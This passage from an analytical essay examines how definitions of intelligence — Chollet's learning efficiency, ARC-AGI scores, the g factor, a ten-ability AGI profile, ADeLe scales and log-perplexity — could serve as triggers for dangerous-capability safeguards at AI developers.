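Chollet illustrates the term with labeled points on a line. A system is given two points, −0.75 labeled false and 0.15 labeled true. The shortest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", which fails if −0.1 also turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. Legg and Hutter's weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations, but Chollet argues that a program needs extra bits to be ready for surprises.

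### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and systems A and B each start with 200 of those bits. The lessons contain another 300, and the systems must work out the last 500. A absorbs the lessons the first time through, while B absorbs nothing until the sixth, so B's experience comes to 6 × 300 = 1,800 bits. The developer of a third system, C, has built in the whole solution. All three are certain to end up equally good at the task, and ω and θ are both 1.

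| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A scores four times as high as B, and C scores zero. If the task is growing a pathogen, all three systems are equally dangerous, but a threshold of 0.5 would require safeguards only for A.

Many language models may resemble C on topics that their training text covers well. That text counts as priors if "the system" means the finished model, and as experience if it means the algorithm that trained the model, but priors and experience are both in the denominator. Making ω very large for dangerous tasks would not help either, because zero times any ω is zero. A developer could lower a model's score on a dangerous task by training the model to do it.

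### How the ARC tests work

Nobody can compute these terms, for the same reason nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research, not as the one true definition, and admits that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical. The alternative is a test that keeps prior knowledge and experience roughly equal for all test-takers.

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which psychologists believe people are born with. The small number of examples limits the test-taker's experience with each rule, and every puzzle has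 a different rule. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first test.

Both tests report the share of puzzles solved, which measures success under controlled conditions, not efficiency itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, introduced a version that measures efficiency. It consists of simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how each game works and how to win. Every move counts as an action, including exploratory moves, but reasoning between moves does not.

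The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the middle finisher, such as the third-best of five. If an AI system takes *a* actions, its score for the level is:

S = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps *h/a* at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Each level is weighted by its number, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

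The number of actions is a reasonable stand-in for E, since each action gives the system one more piece of experience with the game. But the count leaves out experience from before the game, so a developer can still get a high score by training a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which color, yet the model used the correct colors in its reasoning. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

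### From under 1% to 79%

Scores on the first test rose only slightly for years and then jumped. Models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

ARC-AGI-3 fell much faster. These are the results on its standard setup, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface:

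| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Setups adapted to a particular company's models produce much higher scores, up to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

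ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. In an adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra was far less efficient with money. Its 62.7% result cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's paper suggests that a definition could include efficiency in computation, energy or time as well as information, and Astra would still be well behind people on some of those measures.

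The score also depends heavily on the model's reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low, but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. A developer that set a threshold of 50% would also have to specify the reasoning setting, and could not assume that more reasoning always raises the score.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Chollet's definition could help with harms that no threat model describes, because it concerns how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developer has prepared for. A model that can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game and reach it in few moves might do something similar with an industrial control system that no evaluator tested it on.

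A measure of learning could also reveal skills that a model doesn't have yet. A test of laboratory troubleshooting measures only what the model can do that day. If the model learns quickly, an attacker could later raise its skill above the level the developer measured by showing it a few worked examples or some unpublished notes. The original score would stay accurate for longer if the model learned slowly.

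Learning efficiency may matter most for the AI research threshold, since research consists largely of problems that nobody has solved before. Anthropic sets its threshold at AI systems that could replace its research staff, who have to learn things that are not in any training data. A system that cannot adapt could still speed up routine engineering, but it probably could not replace those staff.

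Some evidence suggests that ARC scores can play this role. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the first test with detecting the arrival, at the end of 2024, of models that reason before they answer. Those models later made AI coding tools much more useful. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra raised the standard-setup score, which had been under 1% in March, to well over 50%. It was also the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. This is only one case, and general progress could have caused both results. OpenAI acted on the cyber evidence in August, so the ARC score published in September would not have given it an earlier warning.

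### Harm done with memorized skill

Chollet's argument limits where the definition should apply. Chollet writes that measuring performance on a task is "perfectly appropriate" if doing that task as specified is all that anyone wants from the system. Such a measure falls short when the system must cope with situations its creators did not plan for. A threshold for known biological weapons clearly belongs to the first case, because it describes a task and the harm comes from completing that task, by whatever method.

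One model has already been dangerous in cybersecurity despite a low ARC score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a headline score of 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 for the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that family, solved 34 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's security tests. A dangerous-capability threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have exempted it.

This is a reason not to use learning efficiency as the only trigger, but it doesn't settle whether learning efficiency is a good definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Aguilera Briones goes further and treats performance and learning efficiency as different quantities, not rival estimates of the same one. On that view, a developer could measure both and use each where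 it is relevant to the threat model.

### ARC scores when biological safeguards began

Developers first applied their higher biological safeguards in mid-2025, so we can check what an ARC threshold would have required then. In May, Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI applied its own to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. Both companies acted as a precaution and had not established that their models could give a novice enough help to cause a catastrophe.

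ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 4 at 35.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The closest guide to ChatGPT agent's performance is probably OpenAI's o3, which scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 that May. The average person scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a threshold anywhere near human performance would not have required safeguards for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

A threshold based on ARC-AGI-3 would have been crossed even later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both models from 2026. The first score above 1% on ARC Prize's results page is GPT-5.6's, from July 2026, more than a year after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

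A low ARC score is very weak evidence that a model can't help with a known pathogen. Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about knowledge that a novice lacks, but the ARC puzzles contain no biology, and Chollet designed them so that acquired knowledge would make no difference. The companies may still have been too cautious, and the low scores may have been closer to the truth, but the scores can't establish this. When a missed danger would do far more harm than needless safeguards, such weak evidence does not justify leaving the safeguards out.

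ARC-AGI-1 also ranked the models in the wrong order. The o3 model of December 2024 scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI did not rate o3 High in biology when it released a version the following April. A 50% threshold would have required biological safeguards for the o3 model tested in December and none for Opus 4. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on the public ARC puzzles, which may explain part of its lead.

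ARC-AGI-1 works better as a signal to begin testing. Scores on it rose suddenly in December 2024, five months before Anthropic's decision, and that would have been a good time to start more thorough biological tests. But this depends on choosing the right version. A 50% threshold would have taken effect in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1 and in September 2026 on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize designs each new version around what people can do and current models cannot, so models will usually score low on a new version even if they are dangerous in other ways. Always adopting the latest version in a safety framework would therefore keep postponing the threshold.

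### Does ARC measure more than skill at puzzles?

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) argues that ARC-AGI-1 covers one narrow type of problem. Every rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring a grid or changing a color. A system can check a candidate rule against the examples before it submits an answer, so it can try huge numbers of combinations until one fits. Pfister and Jud think o3 succeeded this way. Most real problems don't allow this. A person planning an experiment has to decide which facts matter and can't run thousands of versions to see which works.

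ARC-AGI-3 answers part of this objection. The player has to find the goal, and each trial counts as an action. The foundation also rejected any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Search still helped early on. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as they could to find a solution, but they scored only 12.58% and 6.71%. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have beaten the human action counts that way.

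It is less clear how far success at these games carries over to other tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, although both tests come from the same designers and assume the same basic knowledge. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

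Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Both could be right. The ARC-AGI-3 score of a model that has learned the conventions of puzzle games and become better at reasoning will reflect both, but only the better reasoning would help it with an unfamiliar attack.

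ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but says that saturating the test is not proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. A test of self-improvement would be much closer to the thresholds for AI research than any of the series' puzzles so far.

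## Intelligence as a profile of measured abilities

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's each produce a single number. Psychologists also report a single number, the IQ, but they calculate it from separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and vocabulary. A developer could set a capability threshold on the separate scores instead of the combined score. In October 2025, a group of researchers published a scheme for scoring AI systems on separate abilities and tried it on two OpenAI models.

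### From correlated scores to the g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence that it recurs across many sets of tests and populations.

Spearman proposed that one hidden variable, the g factor, contributes to every score. A factor model puts the idea into an equation:

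score on test *i* = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

Here g is a person's general ability, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and eᵢ is whatever affects that test alone, such as a knack for anagrams. If scores are standardized and the e terms are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

Researchers cannot observe g directly, but they can estimate each test's loading on g from the correlations between tests. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles reproduce all three correlations, and no other positive loadings do. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that g accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. In real sets of human tests,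 a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

With more tests, the model can fail to fit the data. Five tests have ten correlations but only five loadings, so g may not fully explain the correlations, and what remains often follows a pattern. Vocabulary and reading, for example, may correlate more strongly than g alone predicts, which suggests that both also depend on a narrower verbal ability. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven such abilities, including verbal fluency, spatial visualization and perceptual speed.

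John Carroll reconciled the two views in 1993 by arranging the factors in a hierarchy. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model places g at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. The broad abilities include fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized ability (acquired knowledge and skill). *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) notes that fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows, so two people with the same total score can have quite different abilities.

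### Is g a cause or a summary?

The statistics don't show what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. On these views g is a cause, so someone with more of it does better at everything. Krakauer calls this cause psychological g and distinguishes it from psychometric g, which is only the statistical pattern.

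Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate positively without any general ability. If the mind has 100 independent elements and each test draws on 50 at random, any two tests share about 25 elements, and their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would find a general factor even though no general ability exists. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn mathematics.

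Independently built sets of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95. This shows that g is stable, and people who think g causes test performance can cite it as support, but Thomson's theory predicts much the same result if every set samples widely from the same elements.

The dispute affects what a developer may infer from a harmless test. If a single cause raised all of a model's abilities, strong results in mathematics and reading would be a reason to expect strong results on a dangerous task that nobody can test. If the correlations come from overlap, the strength of that inference depends on how much the harmless task overlaps with the dangerous one. OpenAI must assume a large overlap to draw such an inference from its test on the SHP2 protein.

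### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory, adapts tests that psychologists give to people, and awards up to ten points for each ability. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
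|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
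| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, because neither kept what it had learned from one session to the next. (The scheme does not let a long prompt or a search tool stand in for memory.)

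Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Counting only the first four abilities in the table would put GPT-4 at 45% and GPT-5 at 90%. A chatbot would rely most on those four when giving written advice to a novice, so GPT-5's equal-weight score of 57% makes it look further from that kind of danger than its scores on the individual abilities do.

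The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This protects the definition from developers who train on a known test. It also means two graders can reach different totals, which is tolerable in research but awkward for a threshold that could delay a product, especially if the developer does the grading.

No official score has appeared for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That September, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of the proposed dimensions.

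In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. On the original forecast, a developer that waited for 95% before adding biological safeguards would have a 50% chance of still waiting at the end of 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI added such safeguards in mid-2025.

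Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose their score as a danger threshold, and their paper contains a good argument against using it as one. They define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can design and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure. They write that either type "can arrive before or after AGI". The same is true of AI that conducts all AI research without human input.

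### Adding up one profile in different ways

Because the total adds up scores for ten abilities, a point in mathematics makes up for a missing point in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

Other rules let high scores make up less for low ones. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score. The table below applies these rules to the two models, with each ability scored as a percentage. It also includes each model's strongest ability and a hypothetical GPT-5 that earns three of the ten points for memory storage.

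| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Strongest ability | 80% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the average, but it has made no progress since GPT-4 by the geometric mean or the weakest-link rule. Adding three points to its memory score would barely change the average but would raise the geometric mean from zero to 54%. A threshold of 50% on the average would require safeguards for GPT-5 now, while the same threshold on the geometric mean would exempt it until its memory improved slightly.

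Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that real generality requires adequate ability in every area, and proposes a compromise between these rules. Fourati uses the generalized mean:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

The *s* terms are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the weakest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati worked from an earlier version of GPT-5's profile, with a total of 58%.)

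Fourati replaces zero scores with one millionth of a full score, and so reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0%. Replacing them with one hundredth of a full score would give about 39%. Testers can't tell which figure is right unless they can distinguish no memory from almost no memory.

Fourati cites as evidence for the measure that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2 (about 10% or 18%, depending on the version), and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, and two near matches could easily be coincidence.

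The measure understates the danger of systems with uneven abilities. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score below 40%, even if the missing ability were hearing. Penalizing uneven scores makes sense when assessing whether an AI system can do everything a person can. But a danger threshold has to detect a system that can do one terrible thing, so high scores usually matter more than low ones. The generalized mean can also favor high scores, since it approaches the highest score as *p* increases without limit, but Fourati's range for *p* stops at 1.

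### Factor analyses of AI models

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from research on people. Other researchers have looked for the structure of ability in AI models by using factor analysis, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this method, describes the analogy as mathematical and not cognitive. The method can show which benchmark scores rise and fall together across models, but not that the models have anything like human abilities.

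Most of these studies find a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Their general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

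A general factor in models could arise because developers make models larger and train them with more computation, which improves performance on nearly everything. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Release date has a similar effect, because early models do badly on every benchmark and recent ones do well. Krakauer analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

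The finding also depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. The neuropsychological study takes its strong general factor as a sign that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tests to measure what they miss. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence. According to Krakauer, they found that it resembled crystallized ability and saw little evidence of fluid ability. They tested models that predate the reasoning models of late 2024, so their conclusion may not hold for current ones.

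Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. He suggests that reasoning models introduced a second dimension, with some models better at searching deeply for an answer and others at recalling facts.

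The samples are too small to support this. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. With four models, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary little, which can lower the correlations without any change in the models' abilities. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor.

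He also found that after subtracting the general factor from five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and read this as evidence of specialization under the general factor. But when five benchmarks load almost equally on a component, subtracting it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero, so the correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern of correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did simple arithmetic and coding, which suggests that harder reasoning is partly separate from routine execution.

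The paper on ADeLe, a method of rating AI abilities, raises a more basic objection to factor analysis, which is that it finds only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model can read, or if none can, reading explains none of the differences between them and doesn't appear in the results. This is a serious defect in a tool for setting thresholds. If all leading models learned to troubleshoot virology experiments at about the same level, the analysis would show no virology factor, even though the danger would be greater than when only one model could do it.

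### Scales that predict results on new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided this problem in ADeLe by choosing the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced ADeLe and defined its 18 scales, which include comprehension, attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Each scale has a written rubric that describes what a task at each level demands. A chemistry question might demand a lot of scientific knowledge and hardly any social understanding, and these demands are the same whichever models attempt it.

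The first step is to rate questions on every scale. ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0* covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each ability, the researchers then plot how often an AI system succeeds at each level of demand. The level at which its success rate drops off shows how far the ability extends. Finally, they train a statistical model to predict from a question's ratings whether the system will answer it correctly.

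The researchers tested these predictions on tasks they had left out when fitting the statistical model. They paired questions that an AI system got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often ADeLe predicted a higher chance of success on the question the system got right. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Across 15 AI systems, ADeLe did it between 73% and 85% of the time, with the highest rate for GPT-4o.

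A profile that predicts results on new tasks must capture something about the system, so successful prediction is better evidence for a set of abilities than a high share of explained variation. The particular list of abilities may matter less than one would expect, since the ADeLe Team found that different starting lists work about equally well if researchers then check which scales predict performance.

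ADeLe also showed that some benchmarks poorly match their descriptions. A check of 14 benchmarks compared the abilities their designers claimed to measure with those the questions actually measured. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. A developer who relies on the names of such benchmarks to build a profile could get a "reasoning" score that mostly reflects knowledge.

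In safety testing, evaluators could use the rubrics to rate the steps of a dangerous project, then predict from a model's profile which steps it could do, without asking it to carry them out. This would make the inference from proxy evaluations to the real task more explicit than it is now.

The results so far don't justify relying on such predictions. All 15 systems are old by current standards, the newest being OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They also answered benchmark questions instead of working for hours with tools. Even for GPT-4o, the prediction favored the wrong question in about one of every seven pairs. The most dangerous tasks probably also demand more than any question in the set, so predictions about them would be extrapolations. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions suited to more powerful models and agents.

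### When a test measures something else in a machine

Psychologists face a related problem when they give one test to different groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to:

expected score (given ability and group) = expected score (given ability alone)

A mathematics test written in English lacks invariance if some of the students barely know English. It may rank the fluent students correctly by mathematical ability, but it ranks the others partly by their English, so comparisons between the groups are misleading. In a factor model, invariance requires each test to depend on the same abilities in both groups, with the same loadings and intercept.

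Tests of visual reasoning show how this can fail for AI models. Raven's Progressive Matrices ask people to find the missing piece in a pattern of shapes, and psychologists regard them as a good measure of fluid ability. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems in words instead of images. One engineer enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI without changing their logic, which people would hardly notice, and the models' scores fell sharply.

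Suppose a person and a model reason equally well, and both would score 70 if the problems were given in words. If the images lower the model's score by 25 points, it scores 45 on the standard test, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the person reasons better. The test measures the person's reasoning, but for the model it largely measures vision. If the developer then improves the model's vision, its "reasoning" score will jump even though its reasoning has not improved.

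The abilities themselves may also divide differently in machines. Brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. If he is right, separate scores for language and reasoning may measure two abilities in a person but only one in a model.

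Human tests also leave out what almost everyone can do, since such questions don't distinguish between people, but a model may fail unexpectedly on those tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four versions of a question right. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an uneven profile persisted more than a year after GPT-5.

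These objections have several good replies. Hendrycks and colleagues measure vision separately from reasoning, so a tester who gives the same puzzle in words and images can tell whether a weakness lies in vision or reasoning. A profile can therefore expose a failure of invariance that a single score would hide. Khoja and Hiscott used the results on Raven's matrices this way to argue that the remaining problem was perception.

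Another reply is that a threshold does not need to compare models with people. It only needs to rank models correctly by danger, or at least identify the dangerous ones. If higher scores on some puzzle reliably went with greater help to attackers, a developer could use the puzzle without knowing which ability it measures. This is a fair point, but invariance can also fail between two models. If a company trains its model on similar puzzles, the model's score rises but the ability does not improve, and a common threshold would then treat that model as more dangerous than a rival that can do more harm.

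At a score of 57%, a developer has to infer what an AI system can do on tasks outside the test, and that inference depends on what the scores measure. What they measure arguably doesn't matter near 100%, because a system that performs all the tasks in the definition can do what an educated adult can, by whatever means.

### What a threshold on a profile would look like

A developer could set a minimum for each ability and require safeguards for any model that reaches all of them. A minimum of 5 out of 10 would exempt GPT-5, which scores lower than that on working memory, memory storage, retrieval, vision and speed. Requiring safeguards when any one ability is high enough has the opposite fault, because it would cover harmless devices such as a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic.

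A better rule would start from the ways in which a model could contribute to harm, and list the abilities that each one needs:

require safeguards if, for at least one route to harm, aᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every ability *i* on that route

Here aᵢ is the model's score for an ability and cᵢ is the minimum that the route requires. A weakness lowers the assessed danger only on routes where it would stop the harm. Suppose a model needs at least 7 out of 10 in general knowledge, in reading and writing, and in reasoning to give a novice written advice on causing harm. GPT-5 meets these minimums with scores of 9, 10 and 7, while GPT-4 fails with 8, 6 and 0. If an unattended attack lasting months also required 5 for memory storage, neither model would qualify. The cutoffs are invented, but the example shows how a model's profile can justify safeguards against misuse without implying that the model could act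 alone.

Even this rule has a difficulty with misuse, because the user has abilities too, and the relevant profile is that of the user and the model together. A novice who wants to grow a pathogen can see the flask, handle the equipment and remember what happened yesterday, but lacks specialist knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would therefore offer little protection against that novice, though it lowers the model's total as much as a zero for knowledge would.

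The ten abilities are also too broad to define dangerous capability thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues limit general knowledge to what most well-educated people have encountered and deliberately leave out specialized know-how, so a model could learn a great deal of practical virology without raising its score. The scheme has no score for finding flaws in software either. The profile could therefore miss the one strong ability that an attacker needs.

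A developer could add narrow abilities to the profile, such as troubleshooting virology experiments or writing exploits. CHC theory allows this, since it places dozens of narrow abilities below the broad ones. But the added scores would largely determine which models needed biological or cyber safeguards, and they would closely resemble the domain tests that OpenAI already uses. Scores on the broad abilities would still help explain a result, for example by showing that a model failed a laboratory test because it misread the photographs. The developer would then have warning that better vision alone could take the model over the threshold.

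The full profile is most relevant to thresholds for replacing people. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a system that could fully substitute for its research staff, who must remember months of failed experiments, read charts and judge which idea to try next. A serious weakness in any of these abilities could prevent full replacement, so a rule based on the weakest ability makes more sense here than for misuse. The rule would not work for the other half of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, because a model with no lasting memory could still contribute by writing code for researchers who keep track of past experiments themselves.

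## One general score as a trigger for safeguards

Measuring a full profile of abilities takes many tests, so a developer would like a single number that shows when to begin testing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Pachocki wants AI developers to compare their models by this number and use it in shared safety standards.

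### Prediction as compression

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Post-training then turns this base model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, scores the base model on text it has not seen:

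log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose two models predict the three tokens of "return total /" in a computer program.

| Actual next token | A's probability | A's penalty, −ln *p* | B's probability | B's penalty, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
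| total | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| / | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.77 | | 0.89 |

A is the better predictor. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

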